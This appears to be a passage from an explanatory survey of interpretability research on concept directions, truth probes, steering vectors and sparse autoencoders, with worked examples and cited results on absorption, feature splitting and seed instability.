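The direction for a concept depends on the layer. Henry followed 17 concepts through stretches of layers in 29 models and compared the directions at the start and end of each main stretch. The average absolute cosine was 0.285, while noise in the estimates alone would have lowered it only to about 0.970. A direction from one layer may therefore be a poor match for the same concept a few layers later.

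A direction can also fail on a different kind of text, even at the same layer. Suppose we compute a positivity direction from film reviews and apply it to text messages, and that the average activations are as follows.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Text messages | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The reviews give the direction (1, 1), but praise and complaints in the messages both score zero along it. The direction (1, 0) works for both settings. The second number may track formality, which happened to go with praise in the reviews and with complaints in the messages. In that case it is a spurious correlate and should be left out. But the model may instead encode part of positivity differently in the two settings, and then leaving out the second number loses information.

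Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, designed a method called CARE to deal with both problems. It learns one shared direction and, for each setting, a second direction perpendicular to it, called a residual:

score = (shared direction · activation) + (residual for this setting · activation) + constant

In the example, the shared direction would be (1, 0), and the residuals would be (0, 1) for reviews and (0, −1) for messages. The method fits them together and encourages each residual to predict the label by itself. It can also penalise a shared direction that works better in some settings than in others. If the setting of a new text is unknown, researchers use the shared direction alone.

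They tested it on three concepts. The first was grammatical number, in sentences whose subject was either simple ("The boy") or had a relative clause ("The grandfather that the father visits"). The second was whether the model should refuse a request, which was either phrased directly or disguised, for instance as role-play. The third was toxicity in statements about eight groups of people.

The training data for the first two concepts deliberately included a misleading correlation. Of the singular subjects, 95% were simple, and of the plural ones, 95% had a relative clause. Of the harmless requests, 95% were direct, and of the harmful ones, 95% were disguised. The hardest test reversed these proportions. For toxicity, 65% of the training statements were about LGBTQ people, and the harder tests gave each of the other groups that share in turn.

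Each cell in the table gives the accuracy, then a measure of steering. The researchers steered the model towards the opposite label, such as plural for a singular subject, and compared how likely the original continuation ("is") was relative to the opposite one ("are"). A ratio below 1 means the opposite continuation had become more likely, so lower is better.

| Concept and model | Test texts | Difference of means | Logistic regression | CARE, shared only | CARE, with residual |
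|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 (layer 11) | As in training | 93.3% / 1.55 | 94.4% / 18.0 | 99.7% / 6.50 | 99.8% / 0.51 |
| Number, GPT-2 (layer 11) | Reversed | 6.0% / 0.18 | 31.3% / 25.1 | 82.6% / 9.25 | 84.1% / 1.05 |
| Refusal, Gemma-2B | As in training | 94.7% / 0.007 | 94.5% / 0.25 | 91.0% / 0.011 | 96.7% / 0.013 |
| Refusal, Gemma-2B | Reversed | 44.0% / 0.044 | 46.5% / 0.81 | 81.5% / 0.010 | 43.4% / 0.006 |
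| Refusal, Qwen2.5-7B (layer 15) | As in training | 94.0% / 0.43 | 94.1% / 0.82 | 93.6% / 0.63 | 94.2% / 0.27 |
| Refusal, Qwen2.5-7B (layer 15) | Reversed | 22.7% / 2.20 | 37.2% / 5.38 | 51.5% / 2.76 | 47.3% / 0.76 |
| Toxicity, Ministral-3B | As in training | 78.3% / 0.61 | 78.4% / 0.81 | 87.2% / 0.62 | 79.8% / 0.56 |
| Toxicity, Ministral-3B | Other groups | 69.4% / 0.61 | 72.6% / 0.81 | 79.0% / 0.63 | 73.2% / 0.52 |

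A probe that detected only relative clauses would score 95% on texts like the training data and 5% on the reversed ones. In GPT-2, the difference-of-means probe scored 93.3% and 6.0%, so it had learned to detect almost nothing but relative clauses.

In 28 of 30 combinations of concept, model, layer and test, one of the two versions of CARE was significantly the most accurate method. On average, the better version beat difference of means by 23.2 percentage points. For steering, CARE was best in 19 cases and difference of means in the other 11. Those 11 include the reversed number test in GPT-2, where difference of means got 94% of the examples wrong but still steered best. The researchers therefore point out that successful steering doesn't prove a concept direction is good.

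CARE also has weaknesses. On reversed refusal prompts, its shared direction was right only 51.5% of the time in Qwen, about the same as guessing. In Gemma, adding the residual lowered accuracy from 81.5% to 43.4%. The drop is probably because 95% of the training examples in each setting had the same label, so the residual could learn to favour each setting's usual label. Researchers also have to know which settings matter and label them in the training data.

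The shared direction transferred to new data. It was the most accurate method in 11 of 15 comparisons on groups absent from the toxicity training data. On 400 prompts from a different refusal data set, it scored 79.7% in Gemma, compared with 65.2% for difference of means and 65.7% for logistic regression. Karlekar and colleagues did not test positivity or love, but stories and dialogues would be obvious settings for trying the method on "loving".

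### Truth and the word "not"

Truth is a hard case because the same words can appear in both true and false sentences. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that directions separating true from false statements carry over to statements on other subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked this by training a second classifier on the wording alone. The original probes, trained on statements comparing the size of two numbers, were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, while the wording-only classifier was 49% accurate. This is strong evidence that the direction represents something more general than the wording.

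Transfer was much worse between two similar-looking types of statement. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements were 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate in the larger model. The classifier given only the wording got all of the "smaller than" statements wrong. A high first number tends to make a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false, so a probe that had learned to detect high first numbers would fail in this way.

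Negation causes a similar reversal. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, but the city and country match in both. Suppose an activation contains one number for whether the city and country match and another for whether the sentence is affirmative.

| Statement | Activation | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Paris is in Spain | (−1, 1) | No |
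| Paris is not in France | (1, −1) | No |
| Paris is not in Spain | (−1, −1) | Yes |

A probe trained on the two affirmative statements learns the direction (1, 0), which gives the wrong answer for both negated ones. Training on all four doesn't help, because no straight line separates the true statements, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), from the false ones. The model first has to compute a third number, the product of the two coordinates, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Once the activation includes this product, a single direction can represent truth.

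Real models seem to go through something like this. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the same probes almost always scored false statements above true ones in layers 4 to 10, but they transferred well in the middle layers.

But later layers do not always solve the problem. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes two thirds of the way through the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. It measured the gap between the scores of true and false statements, relative to the spread of those scores. The value is negative when false statements score higher. For probes trained on simple statements and tested on negated ones, it was −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After the models were fine-tuned on example answers, it was 0.69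 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus.

The base models did contain the information, since other probes decoded the truth of every negated statement. The direction from the simple statements only tracked whether the city and country matched. The models' own answers to negated statements were also poor, and in Apertus they tended to be reversed. A truth direction can therefore work very well on a large set of facts and still reverse when someone adds the word "not". Further training can also change the direction.

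### When steering vectors work

In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that a steering vector's effect varied widely across inputs, and that vectors sometimes failed when the prompts changed. Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that vectors with the right effect on average often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. They found steering unreliable when the model did not represent the behaviour along a single coherent direction.

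An average can hide such reversals. If a vector raises a positivity rating by 2 points for 70 of 100 replies and lowers it by 1 point for the other 30, the average change is +1.1. Reporting only this average makes steering look more dependable than it is.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests a way to predict whether steering will work before trying it. The method applies the logit lens at each layer and measures how often the correct next word already ranks first. Across 24 pairs of categories in five models, the highest rate at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. The rate for continents was about 0.7, and steering towards the target continent raised its probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts involving odd and even numbers, the rate was below 0.05, and steering typically changed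 the probability by less than 0.01.

Steering can fail even when the information is present in the activations. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe recovered the answers to over 70% of questions in each of five task types, including arithmetic and geography. The logit lens recovered none of them, and steering in the middle layers had little or no effect. Steering began to work in later layers, where the concept's direction lined up with the words the model was about to produce. Researchers usually steer in the middle layers, and this worked for refusal in another model, so the best layer depends on the concept.

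Billa tested only concepts whose answer is a single word. Success meant raising the probability of that word, so it is not surprising that a measure based on word scores predicts it well. For love, success would be a change in the tone of a whole reply, and the best layer could be different. The measure also gives one prediction for each concept and layer, so it cannot predict which prompts the model will respond to in the wrong direction.

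## Finding features without labels: sparse autoencoders

A probe or a difference of means can't find a feature that nobody thought to label. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found three features for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings it responded to and found readable text. Someone listing features to label would probably have missed the third one.

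Finding such features requires a method that splits unlabelled activations into meaningful parts. Principal component analysis is too limited because it returns at most one direction per dimension, all at right angles to each other, and a model may represent many more features than it has dimensions.

### More features than dimensions

In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more than n features, each with its own direction. Because the directions overlap slightly, an active feature slightly changes the readings of the others. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

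*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a small network can learn to do this. The network compressed five features into two numbers and then had to recover all five, with larger penalties for errors on the more important ones. To recover a feature, it took the dot product of the two numbers with that feature's direction, added a learned constant and replaced any negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU).

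When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important of the five, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, its own reading is 1, its neighbours' readings are 0.31 and the other two are −0.81. Adding a constant of −0.31 and applying ReLU sets the four wrong readings to zero and leaves the right one at 0.69. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both active at strength 1, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which becomes zero. The inactive feature between them has a reading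 of 0.62, which becomes 0.31. The output then contains only a feature that wasn't active, so the arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together.

This experiment shows that superposition can happen, but not that it happens in language models. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition, even apart from Cammarata's doubts about the best-known cases, because they can occur without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two perpendicular features in two dimensions. The features don't overlap, but if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features.

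Bricken's group gives another reason. Suppose a model has to predict four equally common tokens, A to D, with a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training would favour the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition. The group had hoped to build models whose neurons each had one meaning by preventing superposition, but partly because of results like this, they decided to take existing models apart instead.

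### How much noise the overlap adds

Real models have far more room than two dimensions. If features have directions of length 1, the reading of any one of them is

reading = its own strength + the sum over other active features of (strength × cosine with this one)

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096 = 1/64, or 0.016, in size. Suppose we take the dot product of an activation with one feature's direction while 50 other features are active at strength 1. The other features' contributions are as likely to be negative as positive, so they partly cancel and typically add up to about √50 × 0.016 ≈ 0.11 in size. The result is therefore about 1 if the feature is present at strength 1 and about 0 if it is absent, give or take 0.11, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

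Sparsity is essential here. The table shows what happens as more features become active at once, assuming the model has 100,000 inactive features and we count any reading above 0.5 as a detection.

| Other active features | Typical noise | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.3 |
| 500 | 0.35 | 7,600 |
| 5,000 | 1.10 | 33,000 |

These figures assume random directions and features that occur independently. If all 50 overlaps had the same sign, they would add up to 50 × 0.016 ≈ 0.78 instead of 0.11. Shi and colleagues discuss this kind of buildup as a possible explanation of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a network fail. Such changes could activate many overlapping features whose errors all have the same sign. Experiments on small networks support this explanation, but the evidence from large ones is indirect.

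### Inside a sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, it should be possible to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do so, in five steps:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer.
2. The encoder computes a number for each latent: latent = ReLU(encoder weights · activation + constant).
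3. The results form a code, which should consist almost entirely of zeros.
4. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction and adds up the results, plus a fixed offset, to rebuild the activation.
5. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations + λ × sum of the latents

The second part is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Either the decoder's directions have a fixed length or the penalty accounts for their length. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty by making the latents tiny and the directions very long.

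Suppose each activation vector has two numbers and the autoencoder has three latents: praise, with the direction (1, 0); films, with (−0.5, 0.87); and cooking, with (−0.5, −0.87). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and the constants and the offset are zero.

| Text | Activation | Dot products | Code | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
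| Films at strength 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Praise at 2, films at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) |
| All three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

The autoencoder recovers the features of the first two texts exactly. For the favourable film review in the third row, it underestimates the praise feature and misses the film feature. A trained encoder can use different directions from the decoder's, which would fix this case but not every combination at once. In the last row, the three features cancel out, so the text has the same activation as one with none of them. The autoencoder rebuilds that activation exactly but gives the wrong code.

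The first row also shows why the penalty is necessary. The code (3, 1, 1) would rebuild (2, 0) just as well as (2, 0, 0), since the extra 1s cancel out. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 for (3, 1, 1) and 0.2 for (2, 0, 0), so minimizing the loss leads to the code with a single active latent. But the penalty also distorts the strengths slightly. Lowering the praise latent from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but cuts the penalty by 0.005. Later designs avoid this distortion. The TopK autoencoder, for instance, has no such penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each activation.

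### Naming the latents

Training produces numbered latents without names. To name one, researchers usually search a large collection of text for the passages that activate it most strongly, read perhaps 20 of them and write down what they have in common. Nobody can do this for millions of latents, so a language model often does the naming. In Bricken's study, Claude wrote an explanation of each latent from examples, then used only that explanation to predict the latent's activation on 540 tokens it had not seen. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

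Claude also used its explanations to judge which tokens a latent or neuron makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The strongest examples make a label look more accurate than it is. Bricken and colleagues note that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their top examples. Their latent for Arabic script shows a milder form of the same effect. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. That share was 98% when the latent was strongly active, but 25% when it was barely active. Someone who read only the top 20 passages would have thought the latent responded almost exclusively to Arabic script.

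To avoid this, the researchers divided each latent's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each one. They also argue that strong activations deserve the most attention because they have the largest effect on the model's output. This is a good argument for their one-layer model, where the effect is roughly proportional to the activation, but they offer it only as a plausible guess for larger models.

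Top examples also can't show a latent's recall, because they leave out the cases where it should have fired but didn't. For example, the Arabic latent didn't fire on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), but a different latent did. Even a good labelling score is limited evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, because Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got nearly the same scores from autoencoders with partly random weights.

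### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken's group studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations of these neurons and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail. One researcher rated how well a single explanation fitted each latent or neuron, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The group considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, while 0 meant that the rater could not guess what a neuron represented.

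Two further checks suggest that the latents reflect what the model learned. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained a new autoencoder, many of its latents responded to just one token, and the rest mostly made no sense. They also trained a second model from a different random starting point, and the typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in that model, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron. Still, replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions lost 21% of what the MLP contributed to the model's predictions. The researchers also found nothing clearly like the emotion neurons that others had reported in a model trained on images and text.

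When Anthropic announced these results in 2023, it expected that the next main obstacle would be engineering rather than science. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. But 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

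The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made Claude describe itself as the bridge, comes from the largest dictionary. At its strongest, it responds almost only to mentions of the bridge, but at weaker levels it also responds to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. It was, on average, the most active latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Korean, Russian, Greek and several other languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

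Other latents were more abstract. One fired on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on a spelling mistake in an English sentence. Raising its activation on correct code made Claude predict an error message. Lowering it on faulty code made Claude predict the output the code would have produced without the mistake.

Templeton's group chose most of these examples because they were striking or easy to check, but random latents also did better than random neurons. In a random sample of latents, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers, so the autoencoder wasn't just reproducing neurons.

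The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a latent depended mainly on how often it occurred. In a dictionary with N working latents, a concept that occurred slightly less than once in N tokens had a 50% chance of having its own latent. For the largest dictionary, that is slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. "Love" is far more common than that, but the rule comes from words with few other meanings, such as the names of animals and chemical elements. "Love" in a tennis score and "love" in a wedding vow could well activate different latents, and larger dictionaries often split one latent into several narrower ones.

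### Praise, sarcasm and empathy

The Claude 3 Sonnet latents closest to the two running examples concern praise and empathy. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each latent with passages from the 20 that activate it most strongly, so the examples don't show what kind of text activates it weakly.

| Label | Dictionary | What the strongest examples contain |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | 1 million | Flattery of rulers and masters, such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable" |
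| Sarcastic praise | 34 million | Mock compliments, such as a brain so big that it sticks out of someone's ears |
| Empathy, or "yeah, me too" | 34 million | Claims to share someone's situation, such as "I have braces, too" |

A latent for sarcastic praise would be useful for studying positivity because mock compliments use the same words as real ones, so a direction that relies on positive words would probably misclassify them. But the latents for sarcastic and sycophantic praise come from different dictionaries, and the examples don't show whether the sycophantic praise latent also activates on sarcastic praise. Testing both on sincere, flattering and sarcastic versions of the same compliment would settle that.

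The examples don't fully support the "empathy" label. In each one, a speaker claims to have something in common with another person: being an orphan, drinking, or having braces. None of the speakers comforts anyone, and the latent may just respond to statements of similarity, which often contain "too" or "also". One could test this by comparing its activation on "I'm so sorry, that must hurt" and "I take the bus, too". If only the second activates the latent, "empathy" is the wrong label.

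The researchers also steered with the sycophantic praise latent. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally replied that it was an old idiom. With the latent fixed at five times its highest natural value, Claude called the user an unmatched genius. The direction can produce flattery, but the latent never comes close to that value without intervention.

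A test with an ordinary prompt shows more about what the model does unaided. The researchers told Claude that John wants to be alone and had it complete "John feels". They switched off each active latent in turn and measured how much this changed Claude's preference for "sad" over "happy". The two latents with the largest effects were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The sadness latent was active on "John feels" even though the prompt had not mentioned sadness, so Claude had apparently inferred the emotion halfway through its layers and then used it.

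The most active latents are often not the ones that most affect the model's output. When Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. The latent for California ranked 97th by activity.

### How latents work together

Since 2024, much of the work has moved from single latents to how they combine in a calculation. According to Shi's survey, Marks and colleagues (2025) looked for the latents that a 70-million-parameter model uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's performance on this task, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This is a strong result for grammatical number, but the researchers interpreted only smaller sets of latents, which had a faithfulness score of 0.21, where 1 would mean that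 they fully reproduced the behaviour. Performance also collapsed when the researchers removed the part of the residual stream that the autoencoders had failed to reconstruct.

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how latents in one layer activate latents in later ones. The method replaces each MLP with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output instead of reconstructing its input. The graph for a prompt reproduces the model's answer exactly, but only because it includes correction terms for the transcoders' errors. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a token received information from one earlier token and not another.

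Latents can also make a calculation look more fragmented than it is. In one analysis of addition, each sum had its own latent, as if the model looked up the answers in a table. Feucht's group, however, found neurons in Llama that were shared across sums. Autoencoders split Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-counting curve into separate pieces because they represent each feature as a single direction.

Shi's survey also covers one of the few direct comparisons between autoencoders and labelled directions. Makelov and colleagues (2025) studied how GPT-2 small works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Earlier research had shown what information the model needs for this, so they could build a dictionary from averages over labelled sentences and use it as a standard. Autoencoders trained only on such sentences came close to this standard, both at preserving the model's behaviour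 and at changing it in a controlled way. Autoencoders trained on general text did worse on every test, but the researchers had spent less effort tuning them, which may explain part of the gap. If the training text explains the rest, an autoencoder trained on love letters and family conversations might give a cleaner latent for love than one trained on the whole web.

Attribution graphs explain one prompt at a time. To describe how two latents interact in general, researchers would have to read the connection between them from the model's weights. But when directions overlap, interference adds accidental connections between latents to the ones the model needs. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this a central obstacle in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. For one latent in Bricken's one-layer model, the accidental connections were as large as some of the useful ones, so no cutoff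 by size could separate them.

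## Where sparse autoencoder features go wrong

Accidental connections between latents make it harder to interpret a model with a sparse autoencoder. The latents themselves can also be faulty, even when each has a sensible label and convincing examples.

### Splitting

The number of latents researchers give an autoencoder affects which concepts they find. A small dictionary may have one latent for mathematical text, while a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. Bricken's group called this feature splitting. Their smaller dictionary had a single latent for all base64 text, and a larger one had three.

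Splitting a concept across several latents can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens with a capital L and another for tokens with a lowercase l in an autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-2B. A probe using both recognised the letter much better than a probe limited to one, so the latents are easy to combine once someone has found them. But a researcher who searches for the concept of love and finds a latent for wedding vows may not realise that other latents represent other parts of the concept.

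Splitting is more serious when a concept needs several dimensions. Suppose the activations for a concept form a circle of radius 1, as they roughly do for weekdays, and only one latent can fire at a time. A latent whose direction is at an angle θ to an activation can reconstruct it with an error of sin θ at best. Keeping every error below 0.1 then takes 32 latents for the circle and nearly 500 for a sphere. Four latents could reconstruct the whole circle exactly if two could fire together, but the sparsity penalty would then be as high as 1.41 for some activations, compared with 1 when a single latent fires.

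Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the number of latents used to represent a concept grows exponentially with the concept's number of dimensions, and that the standard training objective favours splitting the concept this way. Their design gives each latent a small group of directions instead of one and applies the sparsity limit to groups, so a single latent can represent a whole multidimensional concept, such as a circle. They report less splitting and absorption in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, with about half the usual training data. Their guarantee holds only if a group has at least as many directions as the concept has dimensions.

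### Absorption

Absorption is a kind of splitting in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" as the direction (0, 1). Since "short" starts with S, its activation is (1, 1), while the activation for "sun" is (1, 0). The table compares two dictionaries. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the latents.

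| Token | Separate latents: "starts with S", "short" | Cost | With absorption: "starts with S", "short" | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "short" | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the latent for "short" has the direction (0.71, 0.71), which combines both features. At a strength of 1.41, it reconstructs "short" as (1, 1). The encoder of the "starts with S" latent has the weights (1, −1), which give 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct both tokens exactly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours a latent for "starts with S" that never fires on "short".

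Chanin and colleagues prove that this kind of absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only together with another. They also trained a small autoencoder on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature depended on another. Partial absorption occurred even when the specific feature appeared with the general one only 95% of the time. The general latent then fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present.

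To look for absorption in real models, the researchers used first letters, because the right answer is known for every token. One latent in Gemma-2-2B seemed to represent "starts with S" and fired on most such tokens, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the probe's direction from this latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

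They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained by others, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their rates are probably too low, because they counted only cases where the general latent didn't fire at all and a single other latent clearly fired in its place. Changing the sparsity didn't solve the problem, and none of the autoencoders matched a linear probe. Very sparse autoencoders tended to have precise latents that missed many cases, while less sparse ones tended to have latents that caught more cases but also fired when they shouldn't.

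A latent for positivity could have the same kind of gap. "Superb" is nearly always praise, so a latent for that word could absorb the positive direction, and the positivity latent would then not activate on "superb", one of the clearest examples of the concept. This gap would not be visible in the positivity latent's top examples.

The best-known fix for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder. Its first latents must reconstruct activations on their own, so general concepts can't be left to the more specific latents that come later. In a March 2025 progress report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that this fairly small change seemed to have reduced absorption substantially.

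### No unique set of units

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list a model's true features. Such a list should be complete, and its entries should not break down into smaller ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested for both properties in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

To test whether smaller dictionaries miss information, "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and copied latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If a copied latent improves the reconstruction, it adds information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now counts it twice. A latent usually helped if its cosine similarity with every latent in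 the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were below that threshold when compared with the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On text containing the phrase, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice the increase in the larger dictionary's error.

Larger dictionaries therefore find new concepts as well as splitting old ones, but they also merge concepts. A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one of them. The sparsity penalty rewards this merging for the same reason that it rewards absorption, even though "blue square" adds no information to "blue" and "square".

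To find out whether real latents are such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the directions of another autoencoder's 49,152 latents. The new autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four to represent each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

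These results are strong evidence that latents often have parts, but the parts don't fully account for the latents. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. "Famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck, so some of the unexplained variance may be specific to Einstein. In practice, the dictionary size should suit the task, as Leask et al. also conclude. A small dictionary might have one latent for affection, and a large one might have separate latents for a parent's affection and a partner's, but we couldn't tell from either how many kinds of love the model represents.

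### Different seeds, different latents

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If autoencoders find features that exist independently of them, changing only the seed should have little effect on which features they find. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds on the same data in the same order, then matched their latents. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. The pairs shared only 42% of 32,768 latents for a model with 160 million parameters, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

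The share of latents that appeared in only one run fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine runs, each using a different seed, it was still about 35% for the smaller model. Some of these latents had good labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run can miss concepts that another run would find.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported a more encouraging result, that its training was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and an older design, both of which they found increase the overlap between features learned from different seeds.

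Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured stability more precisely in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents recurred either nearly always or almost never. The table compares four designs, including JumpReLU autoencoders, in which each latent has its own threshold for firing, and hierarchical TopK autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct activations well at several levels of sparsity.

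| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At similar sparsity, the designs that reconstruct activations best are the least stable. Longer training reduces the share of unstable latents in the TopK design, but that share levels off at about 8%.

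The unstable latents are numerous, but they matter less than the stable ones. They fire less than half as often and tend to respond to capitals, punctuation or fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the lower frequency, but removing the stable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

Although individual unstable latents change from run to run, together they span nearly the same region of activation space each time, so they are not just noise. An experiment with artificial data in 32 dimensions reproduced this, using 80 features in ordinary directions and 20 in a single plane. The latents for the 80 features recurred almost every time, while those for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

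One fix is to pool the latents from several runs, remove duplicates, keep the ones that recur most often and briefly train the resulting dictionary. This dictionary was more stable and reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, but the method requires training several autoencoders. For someone who finds a latent for love, a precaution that takes less work is to check whether it reappears with a few other seeds.

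### What the reconstruction leaves out

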